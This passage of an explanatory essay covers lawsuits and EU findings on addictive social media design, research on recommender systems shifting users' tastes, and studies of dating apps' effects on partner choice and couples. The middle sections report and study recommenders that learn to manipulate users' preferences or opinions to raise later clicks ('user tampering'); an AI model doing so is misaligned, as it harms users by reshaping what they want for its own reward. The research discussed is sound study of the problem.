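American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that the user never reaches the end. These features remove a natural place to stop, whereas likes and matches reward something the user has done. The verdict concerned harm to one woman, so it does not establish how often these designs harm other people.

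Other American claims have had mixed results. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In 2024, a California state judge dismissed claims by school districts that social media addiction had drained their counselling budgets and other resources. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, the legal scholar Goldman (2024) welcomed the decision and argued that the districts were blaming social media for problems with many overlapping causes.

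Batt and Dinçer (2025) report in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that in 2025 a California court let experts testify about social media addiction. The court allowed a jury to consider the experts' evidence without deciding whether it was correct. A federal appeals court also let a California law on children's social media addiction take effect while an industry group challenges it.

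On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission believes that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them on "autopilot" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

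The European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to *Comisia Europeană*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, the Commission also said that TikTok had ignored possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Both are worth checking, but someone can open an app often without using it compulsively. The Commission suggested that TikTok turn off infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender.

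The Commission's finding against TikTok is preliminary, and TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover only if it confirms the breach. Hutchinson (2026), in *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July 2026.

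On 6 November 2026, according to the date in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the European Commission addressed TikTok's recommender itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, also a preliminary finding, the Commission objects to a "rabbit hole effect". The term usually refers to a feed that responds to a user's interest in a subject by showing more and more of the same.

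## How a recommender can change what its users want

A rabbit hole can form without any change in what the user likes. If Nadia has always liked videos about abandoned buildings, her feed may show her more and more of them because the recommender is getting better at predicting her existing taste. But if she comes to like them because the feed keeps showing them, the recommender has caused a preference shift. Such a shift can raise engagement, so software designed only to maximise clicks may produce one.

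### Why changing a taste can earn more clicks

Suppose a feed has only two kinds of clip, A and B, and shows Nadia twenty clips, one at a time. Her taste for B is a number, t, which starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 each time she sees B, up to 1. She clicks on B with probability t and on A with probability 0.6 × (1 − t).

At the start, she has a 48% chance of clicking A and a 20% chance of clicking B, so a system that maximises the chance of the next click shows A. Showing A leaves her taste unchanged, so the system shows it all twenty times and gets an average of 20 × 0.48 = 9.6 clicks. A system that plans over all twenty steps shows B every time and gets an average of 16.4.

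| Step | Chance of a click on B, if the feed always shows B | Total clicks so far, always B | Total clicks so far, always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.36 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.32 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 9.60 |

The planning system gets about half a click less than the other system over the first three steps and takes the lead at the seventh. By the end, Nadia clicks on every B and would never click on an A. Both systems maximise clicks, and they differ only in how far ahead they count them. Nadia may be happy with her new taste, so the example doesn't show that the shift is bad for her.

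Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to build systems that plan ahead. The software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence, where the reward is a number such as clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use this method.

These systems usually give later rewards less weight. If each step counted half as much as the one before, always showing A would be worth 0.96 clicks and always showing B would be worth 0.60, so the software would show A and leave Nadia's taste unchanged. The incentive to change her taste depends on how much weight the designers give to later rewards.

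### Short-sighted systems move tastes too

The short-sighted system left Nadia's taste unchanged only because her taste for B started low. If Priya's starts at 0.4, B has a 40% chance of a click and A has 36%, so the same system shows her B, and her taste for B reaches 1 after six showings. If Ruth's starts at 0.3, A has a 42% chance and B has 30%, so the system always shows her A and her taste for B stays at 0.3. The gap between the two women's tastes grows from 0.1 to 0.7, although the system only ever shows each of them the item she is more likely to click.

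In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study a contextual bandit, a type of recommender that uses information about the user and responses to past recommendations to choose the next one. It is designed for users whose tastes are fixed, but in their model tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The researchers replace the random sequence of recommendations and responses with its average course, which they describe with differential equations. They use these to work out where the recommender and its users' tastes end up in the long run.

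Under some conditions the bandit still learns what its users like, despite its false assumption. But its effect on them depends on how it balances exploitation (showing what currently looks best) against exploration (trying other things). More exploitation can polarise users' preferences. The short-sighted system in the example only exploits, and it drove Priya's and Ruth's tastes apart. A feed that chose clips at random would eventually take both of them to 1, so it would change their tastes without polarising them.

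Lankireddy and colleagues describe similar results from other models. In one, less random recommendations were more effective but polarised opinion more. In another, engagement rose while preferences became less diverse. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) also reports polarisation in a simulation based on 40,000 news articles. A method based on calibration, which usually means keeping the mix of recommendations close to the mix of the user's past choices, slowed the polarisation but left plenty of room for improvement.

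### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates users' opinions or tastes to get more engagement later. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The software has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

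The articles Alice reads may change her interests, which affect what she clicks on later. A recommendation can therefore change the software's later reward by changing her interests. The software can learn to take advantage of this even without an explicit model of her interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering by imagining the same software trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the software would then make a different choice in at least one situation, the real version is exploiting user tampering. The planning system in the example above meets this definition, because it would show A to Nadia if her taste were fixed. The short-sighted system changes Priya's taste too, but it doesn't meet the definition, because it would show B to Priya in either world.

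Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action. The software made thirty recommendations to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people click more on posts from their own. This assumption simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues.

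With left-wing users, the software spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked, since it couldn't change them. It went through the same phases with simulated users it had not been trained on.

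So software can learn this strategy without anyone programming it to polarise people. But a much cruder strategy, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the software tampered with users even though doing so earned little extra reward. The same result suggests that a company in this position could avoid tampering without giving up much.

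People could also use a recommender to manipulate users deliberately. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards that encouraged software to influence simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that current systems are capable of it.

### When short-sighted training fails

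Training a recommender only on the next click is meant to give it no credit for tastes it changed earlier, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this precaution can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change an algorithm causes in its own future data, for example by changing its users. The incentive to cause it is "hidden" if the change would improve the algorithm's results but the algorithm would not learn to make it, however long it trained.

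In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its past self. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. If it learns only from its present reward, it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that tended to cooperate scored well because they had cooperated in the previous round, so they multiplied. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, even though each still learned only from its present reward.

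A system can fail the test even without this competition. In three of five runs, Q-learning that ignored all future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current action was usually the same as its previous one, so it mistakenly credited the current action with points the previous one had earned.

Companies run a similar competition when they compare versions of a feed. Suppose engineers test a version that always shows Nadia A against a faulty one that always shows B. If they stop after five steps, A leads by 2.4 clicks to 2.0, and they discard the faulty version. If they wait for twenty steps, B leads by 16.4 to 9.6, and they keep it. Neither version plans ahead, but with the longer test the engineers choose the one that changes the user. This is a side effect of a sensible practice, since longer tests are better at detecting clickbait that drives people away.

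Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Its users became more interested in any topic it put at the top of the page, and the more that topic interested them, the more they used the service. Training a population of recommenders made them accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of one type of user. A recommender can therefore become more accurate partly by losing the people whose clicks are hard to predict, which is another form of attrition.

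The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from any change it made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Measuring shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that before companies release a new recommender, they should estimate how it will change its users' tastes. A company can't see those tastes, but it has records of what it offered users and what they chose. The researchers trained a neural network on such records to infer the tastes that would best explain each user's next choice. To test a new recommender, they had it choose what to offer a simulated user, used the trained model to sample a likely choice, added that choice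 to the user's history and repeated the process.

The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, but in the researchers' tests it still worked fairly well when this assumption was somewhat wrong.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, representing each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. With certain other tastes, they would choose less randomly and so engage more with a recommender. At each step, users shifted towards tastes that would suit the content they expected to see. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

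With random recommendations, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed them strongly into one small region of the circle. A short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

The researchers considered it relatively safe for users to keep their original tastes or to develop the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. They scored the items each user chose by the user's actual tastes at the time and by each of these two baselines. The penalised recommenders tried to maximise the sum of all three scores, while the others maximised only the first.

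| Recommender | Score by actual tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The totals don't match the sums exactly because of rounding. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning gave users items they had come to value highly but that would have been worth nothing to them with their original tastes. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to both baselines.

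With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, below its level under the ordinary short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised system has the highest total, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates of these scores. When the researchers trained the unpenalised system on the network's simulated users, the network estimated the system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. But the network's estimates still correctly ranked this system far below the penalised one.

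The worked example shows that such a penalty may not be enough to change what the system shows. Suppose the system adds the clicks each clip would have got if Nadia had kept her original taste. Always showing B now scores 16.4 + 4 = 20.4, and always showing A scores 9.6 + 9.6 = 19.2, so the system still shows B. If the added term counts double, showing A scores higher, by 28.8 to 24.4. Somebody therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize a shift.

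The choice of baseline is just as important. If a feed showed Nadia A or B at random, her taste for B would reach its maximum within twenty steps nearly nine times out of ten. A penalty that used random recommendations as its baseline would therefore treat a strong taste for B as natural.

Using her original tastes as the baseline avoids this, but that baseline can become outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe somebody who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, and whom the system then serves poorly because it relies on an old record of their interests. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. A penalty has to exclude changes that would have happened without the feed, and even some of the changes the feed causes may be welcome.

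### Displayed ratings and people's own ratings

The users described so far in this section were imaginary. With real people, researchers have often studied the simpler question of whether a recommender's prediction influences the rating a person gives afterwards. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, published in 2013, describes three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them.

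Participants' own ratings shifted towards the ratings the system displayed, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect was linear, so a displayed rating that was twice as far off moved people's ratings about twice as much. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

A user's rating can change without her taste changing. Suppose Nadia would have given a programme three stars, but gives it three and a half after seeing a predicted rating of four and a half. She may have enjoyed it more because she expected to, or she may only have become less sure how to use the scale. To find out, researchers could check a month later whether she chooses another episode when no rating is shown.

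The system's data are distorted either way. Its prediction was off by one and a half stars, but it will record an error of only one, so it will look more accurate than it is. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that distorted ratings also go back into the recommender and make its later recommendations worse. One remedy the researchers explore is an algorithm that corrects ratings after users submit them.

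### Experiments with video recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants started with an assigned video, then chose each later one from four recommendations, up to five in all.

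For some people, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed, while for others three agreed and one disagreed. Everyone took a survey about a week before the session and again right after it.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points in each group. The slanted recommendations sometimes also changed how long people stayed. In one experiment, they led moderates who started with a liberal video to spend 7.3 minutes longer on the site, a large effect given that the average session lasted 23 minutes.

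Their opinions hardly moved. The researchers measured views on each policy on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). All but two of the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and both exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 toward the conservative end of the scale, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction. A shift of 0.03 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving one step on every five-point question.

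The first video had a clearer effect. Moderates' views differed depending on whether the researchers started them with a liberal or a conservative video. Some of the estimated differences were two or three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. This suggests that videos can persuade people, but that changing one recommendation in four did not change what they watched enough to shift their views much in one session.

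The fourth experiment tested a rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no substantial effect on participants' attitudes. Liu and colleagues had to construct the sequences themselves because the YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme. Extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones. YouTube may have worked differently before it changed its algorithm in 2019, and TikTok may work differently now.

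These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a single session on YouTube radicalises people in large numbers. They don't rule out effects on a few vulnerable people or effects that build up over years. They concerned two political issues on which many people have already made up their minds, and users may be easier to influence on a subject they have never thought about. None of the experiments measured what people want in a partner.

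Longer studies have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Two of the experiments on X's feed found small shifts, one in political opinions and one in warmth towards the opposing party. A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre warns against generalising too far from the shift in warmth, because the experiment took place during the most heated phase of the 2024 American election and the participants' feeds were already full of politics.

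### Why the size of the effect is unknown

Simulations can show that an incentive to change users follows from certain assumptions, but not how easily real people change. The 0.1 rise in Nadia's taste each time she sees B is an assumption of the worked example. If the rise were 0.01, always showing B would earn 5.9 clicks over twenty steps, far fewer than the 9.6 from showing A, and the planning system would not change her taste. The break-even point is a rise of about 0.03. Nobody knows whether real users' tastes shift by more or less than that, and the answer probably differs between people and subjects.

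Carroll and colleagues deliberately simulated a setting in which reinforcement learning would gain from shifting users' preferences, and they warn that not every real setting will be like that. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the model of polarisation in their simulation greatly simplified.

An experiment that surveys real people immediately after a single session can't show whether small shifts in opinion would add up over many sessions. The first three YouTube-style experiments could reliably detect shifts only if they were at least 0.02 to 0.04. Suppose one session moves people by 0.01. If the whole shift lasts, fifty sessions will move them by 0.5, half the length of the scale. If nine tenths of the accumulated shift fades before each new session, the total will never exceed about 0.011.

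Larger samples would help but are expensive, because detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as many people. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube-style study, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge practical limits to what academic experiments can detect.

A platform could run a much better test by randomly assigning users to different recommenders for a year and occasionally asking all of them to choose from the same varied set of items. Without this common set, the platform can't tell whether Nadia clicks on more Bs because she likes them more or because her feed has little else. It would also have to keep surveying people who left, to avoid mistaking attrition for a change in taste. Afterwards, it could give everyone the same feed and see how quickly the differences faded.

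The same trial could test the method that Carroll and colleagues propose. The company would use its old records to predict how each recommender would change people's choices from the common set, then compare the predictions with the choices people made. If the predictions were accurate, the company could screen later recommenders before trying them on millions of people.

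## What dating apps do to partner choice and to couples

No dating company has published a trial that long, but OkCupid has published a shorter one on how its match scores affect people's choices. OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder described it in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014).

### A false match score

OkCupid calculated its match scores from users' answers to questions. Each user also chose the answers they wanted from a partner and how much each question mattered, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory", as Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid*. Suppose Nadia gives 50 points to a question about children and 10 to one about religion, and Ben gives the answer she wants on children but not on religion. He earns 50 of her 60 points, or 83%. If she earns 60% of his points, their match score is the geometric mean of the two percentages, √(0.83 × 0.60), or 71%. OkCupid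 lowered the score for pairs who had answered few of the same questions.

In the experiment, OkCupid took pairs with a true score of 30% and told them it was 90%. Malysz, citing Forbes, reports that the chance of a first message rose from 14.2% to 16.9%, and the chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages rose from about 10% to 17%. At those rates, we would expect 1,000 such pairs to have about 14 conversations if they saw the true score and 29 if they saw the false one. Most of the increase came from first messages leading to conversations more often, rather than from more people sending a first message.

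Rudder concluded that people like each other because they are told they are compatible. One of his commenters suggested more cautiously that people who trust the site will give a 90% match more of a chance, even if they are bored. The result was based on whether people exchanged four messages, so it doesn't show whether they went on a date.

OkCupid also took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed them one of those three scores at random, so the score they saw was wrong two thirds of the time. Pairs did best when they were a good match and were told so. But Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, points out that actually being a good match made less difference than one might expect, at least within four messages. One of her readers complained that OkCupid had not published enough data to show whether the differences were due to chance.

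The experiment changed the displayed score, and Rudder does not say whether it also changed the order of profiles. It is therefore evidence about how a recommendation's label affects users. Such a label can make the software look more accurate than it is.

Rudder reports two other findings suggesting that choices on a screen are a poor guide to how dates go. When OkCupid hid the text of some profiles, the ratings hardly changed, and he estimates that the text makes up less than 10% of what people think of a profile. People who used the company's blind-date app had a good time more or less regardless of their date's looks, yet the same women were as choosy about looks as everyone else when they went back to the website. People who volunteer for blind dates are unusual, but software that learns from swipes may be learning preferences that matter much less in person.

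### Race in recommendations

An app can also affect whom people choose by deciding which profiles they see. Nader argues in *Dating Through the Filters* that collaborative filtering carries racial patterns from users' past behaviour into new recommendations. If Asian women on an app tend to reject Black men, the software can learn not to show Black men to a new user whose swipes resemble theirs, even if she would have liked them.

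There is good evidence of racial patterns in users' choices. In OkCupid's data from 2009 to 2014, users generally preferred people of their own race, and most groups of men rated Black women's profiles lower than other women's. Nader also cites a study in which Black users were ten times more likely to contact white users than white users were to contact Black users. Some of that gap could be because most users are white, so there are more white users to contact.

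Nader argues that the recommendations change behaviour, which produces new data and makes later recommendations even more racially divided. His evidence comes from online shops, YouTube, the OkCupid experiment and a simulation in which collaborative filtering made users behave more alike without necessarily giving them better choices. None of this evidence measures this feedback loop on a dating app.

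Whether the loop occurs depends on how the software treats profiles a user never saw. Suppose Ruth likes one man in five, whatever his race. Her app shows her 80 men of her own race and 20 others, so she likes 16 and 4. If the software counts only likes, 80% of hers went to men of her own race, and it may show her even more of them. If it divides likes by the number of profiles shown, the rate is 20% for both groups, which is no reason to show her more men of her own race. Either way, most of the men she matches with will share her race, although her taste has not changed.

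Nader favours adding some random profiles to the recommendations. This would show people like Ruth a wider range of men and give the software better data about her. Whether an app should work against the preferences of users who do care about race is a moral question.

His clearest example is Coffee Meets Bagel, an app that sends users a few suggestions each day. In 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that some users who had stated no ethnic preference were getting only people of their own ethnicity. The company explained that it took "no preference" to mean that a user didn't care about ethnicity, not that they wanted variety. It therefore sent these users people who strongly preferred the users' ethnic group. It added that, according to its data, users who state no preference still tend to prefer their own ethnicity.

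Much of this could happen even if the company assumed nothing about its users, though Nader sees it as software overriding what they say they want. Suppose 100 men on the app share Ruth's ethnicity and 100 do not, and half of each group will only consider women of their own ethnicity. All 100 men in her group would consider her, but only 50 of the others would. If the app starts with the men who insist on her ethnicity, her first 50 suggestions will all share it because of the men's preferences, not a guess about hers. The company's claim about what its users really prefer is weaker, because people who mostly see their own group will mostly like people from it.

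### Aiming for more popular partners

Users also sort themselves by popularity. Elizabeth Bruch and Mark Newman studied this in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (2018), using messages between heterosexual users of a free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They calculated desirability with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A user's score depends on how many people write to them and how desirable those people are.

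On average, both men and women wrote to people about 25% more desirable than themselves. The bigger the gap, the less likely they were to get a reply. Aiming high can still make sense when sending a message takes little effort. Suppose Nadia has a 30% chance of a reply from a man as popular as she is, and a 20% chance from a more popular man whose reply she would value twice as much. If a reply from the first man is worth 1 to her, writing to him is worth 0.30 on average and writing to the more popular man is worth 0.40, although he usually won't reply.

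People of similar popularity are more likely to reply to each other, so the pairs who end up talking should be more evenly matched than the first messages suggest. Bruch and Newman did not compare the site with offline dating, so their results don't show that it made people aim higher. People may always have aimed this high but known fewer people to approach. The site's search results may also have influenced who wrote to whom.

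### Tinder's arrival at American colleges

To find out whether an app affects sex and relationships, researchers need a group of people who used it more than others for reasons unrelated to their love lives. In *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) came close to finding such a group through Tinder's early marketing, which recruited students through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American colleges. Tinder's representative at Tufts University estimated in 2013 that 80% of Tufts club members used the app, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

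The researchers used about 1.1 million survey responses from students at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. They compared club members with other students at the same college in the same semester, and measured how the gap between them changed after Tinder's full launch in the summer of 2013. For example, if members had averaged 2.0 sexual partners and other students 1.4 before the launch, and 2.3 and 1.5 afterwards, the gap would have grown from 0.6 to 0.8, and the estimated effect would be 0.2. This method removes lasting differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally. It assumes that the gap would not have changed without Tinder, which is plausible because the gap had been fairly steady before the launch.

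| Outcome | Change among club members relative to other students | Average for all students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | +0.22 | 1.49 |
| Had sex in the past 30 days | +2.9 percentage points | 52% |
| In a relationship | No clear change | 47% |
| Living with a partner | No clear change | 11% |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | +1.9 percentage points | 8.7% |
| Diagnosed with or treated for chlamydia in the past year | +0.6 percentage points | 1.3% |

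Some of the increase in chlamydia may reflect more testing, since students also became more likely to have had an HIV test. The share who reported an abusive or difficult relationship did not clearly change. Members' mental health improved slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, and by more when the analysis left out students who had been sexually assaulted. The researchers speculate that attention on the app improved some students' self-image.

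These figures compare two groups that both used Tinder, so they understate its effect on an individual user. If Tinder use was 40 percentage points higher among members than among other students, as the Tufts estimate suggests, the increase is about 0.55 partners per additional user. Büyükeren and colleagues warn that this calculation relies on a single rough figure.

They also conclude that Tinder increased inequality in dating, especially among men. The share of members with more than eight partners in a year rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to other students, about a third of the average for all students. The share with at least one partner rose by 3.1 points, less than a twentieth of the average. The share with many partners therefore grew more in proportional terms. But because the share with at least one partner also rose, this isn't evidence that the most popular students left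 the rest without partners.

The finding that relationships didn't change may not hold for everyone. At colleges with many club members, students who weren't members also had more sexual partners after Tinder's launch and became more likely to live with a partner. These estimates come from comparing whole colleges and are less precise.

The effects were larger at big universities and among students in their first years, who have more strangers to meet. Büyükeren and colleagues take this as a sign that Tinder worked partly by making partners easier to find. But Tinder also ranked the profiles users saw and spared them open rejection by telling them only about mutual likes. Students got these features together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the ranking. After 2016, the results may also include the effect of Bumble, which recruited students in a similar way.

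### Marriage between groups

Couples resemble each other more than random pairs would, which researchers call assortative mating. Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, looked at 766,074 American household heads who married between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race and 44.2% had a spouse with the same level of education. (Assortative mating can also affect the inheritance of traits, to the extent that those traits are heritable.)

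Dating apps could make couples less alike by introducing people from different circles, or more alike by making it easier to find someone similar. Josué Ortega and Philipp Hergovich modelled the first possibility in *The Strength of Absent Ties* (2017). In their model, people want a partner with a compatible personality and mostly know others of their own race. Online dating adds a few random links between the races. If people can only marry those they are directly linked to, interracial marriage increases with the number of new links. If they can also marry friends of friends, even a few links lead to almost complete integration, because someone who meets one person of another race online can then meet that person's friends.

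The model fits the rise in American interracial marriage, but the rise began long before online dating. The model is more useful as an estimate of how wider access to partners could affect interracial marriage if race didn't influence people's choices, though OkCupid's data suggest that it often does.

In a draft of *Online Exogamy Reconsidered*, Thomas (2019) used American surveys from 2009 and 2017 to compare couples who had met online with couples who had met offline, adjusting for the diversity of their local areas. Partners who had met online were more likely to differ in race, religion and whether they had a college degree, but they were closer in age. They were no more or less likely to differ in politics.

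Thomas estimates that meeting online directly accounts for only a small part of the recent increase in mixed couples. This can be true even if couples who meet online are noticeably more likely to be mixed. Suppose 20% of couples who meet online are interracial, compared with 15% of other couples. If the share of couples who meet online rises from zero to 30%, the interracial share of all couples rises only from 15% to 16.5%.

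Some of the difference may come from who looks for a partner online. Thomas expects people to search online more if they have few options offline, as do those seeking a same-sex partner, middle-aged and divorced people, and most Black women in the United States. People with few options may also be more willing to accept a partner from another group. People who were already open to such a partner may also be more likely to search online. In that case the internet has not changed their preferences, but it may still have caused some of their marriages, because the couple might never have met without it.

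### What differs between platforms

Hwang and colleagues tested whether same-race marriages became more or less common in a state as each of eleven platforms rose or fell in popularity there. They adjusted for local racial attitudes, the make-up of the population and long-term trends. No public data exist on how many people used each platform in each state, so they measured popularity by how often people searched for the platform's name on Google. The table gives the results for some of the platforms.

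| Platform | Race filter | Change in same-race marriages when popularity rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9 percentage points |
| MeetMe | None | No clear change |
| eHarmony | For paying users | −0.4 percentage points |
| Match.com | For paying users | +0.5 percentage points |
| Zoosk | For all users | +0.5 percentage points |
| Hinge | For all users | No clear change |
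| Coffee Meets Bagel | For all users | No clear change |

The researchers point out that Tinder's estimated effect of 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the total fall in same-race marriages in their data between 2008 and 2018. But with all eleven platforms in the analysis, the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 2 points.

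It also implies a large effect per couple. If one new marriage in ten began on Tinder, those couples would have to be 9 percentage points more likely to be interracial than they would otherwise have been. Only about 12% of all marriages in the sample are interracial. An effect that large is possible, but Thomas found a small overall contribution, which gives some reason to expect a smaller one.

Race filters don't fully explain the differences between platforms. Tinder has no race filter, while Match.com and Zoosk do, which fits that explanation. But Hinge also has one and shows no clear effect, and eHarmony offers one to paying users yet seems to reduce same-race marriage. The researchers also checked which filters existed in 2022, four years after their marriage data end. Coffee Meets Bagel shows no clear effect, but this method could easily miss the effect of a small app, so there could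 still be racial patterns in its suggestions.

The links with education were weaker. Only the popularity of Coffee Meets Bagel had a clear effect, reducing the share of couples with the same level of education by 0.4 percentage points. Findings from one platform evidently don't always apply to another. Hwang and colleagues cite a study of a South Korean dating site that reduced pairing by occupation but increased pairing by education.

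### What users do with filters

Hwang and colleagues surveyed people about all their past relationships, their preferences and the filters they had used on dating platforms. Women, Black people and older people were less likely to date online, while LGBTQ people, high earners and people in densely populated areas were more likely to. Online daters who strongly preferred a partner of their own race were more likely to use a race filter.

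The researchers then compared different relationships of the same person, so that lasting personal traits could not explain the differences. In densely populated areas, a partner people met online was less likely to be of their own race than one they met offline, unless they strongly preferred someone of their own race. In sparsely populated areas, meeting online made no clear difference overall, but people who used a race filter were more likely to end up with a partner of their own race. This was mainly true of those with a strong preference. People with an equally strong preference who did not use the filter were no more likely to find such a partner.

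This suggests that filters help people act on a preference that would be hard to satisfy locally. A man who wants a partner of his own race may know few suitable women in a small town, but with a filter he can search the whole region. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who set a filter may care more about race than others who give the same answer in a survey. Comparing the same person's relationships doesn't settle the question either, because their preferences may have changed from one relationship to the next.

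Users decide whom to exclude with a filter, though the company decides whether to offer the filter and whether to charge for it. With ranking, by contrast, users generally can't see whom the app has moved down the list or why.

### How the relationships turn out

The most favourable evidence about couples who met online comes from *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (2013), by John Cacioppo and colleagues. They surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. About 6% of marriages between people who met online had ended in separation or divorce, compared with nearly 8% of marriages between people who met offline. Among those still married, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 for people who had met online and 5.48 for the others.

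Both differences are small, and the dating site eHarmony paid for the research. The marriages were also recent, so the survey could not show how long they would last. According to Nader, only about half of the online meetings took place on dating sites. Many of the others presumably happened in chat rooms, games and social networks, without a matching algorithm.

By contrast, a 50-country survey by Kowal and colleagues found that people who had met their partner online reported lower relationship satisfaction and less intimacy, passion and commitment than those who had met offline. The researchers suggest that couples who meet offline may have more similar backgrounds, which could make life together easier. If so, the difference would come from access to a wider range of people, not from bad recommendations.

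The two surveys are hard to compare because one covered American marriages, mostly from before swiping apps, while the other covered married and unmarried couples around the world. People who date online may also differ from others in ways that affect their relationships. For example, someone who turned to an app after several painful break-ups might be less satisfied with any partner.

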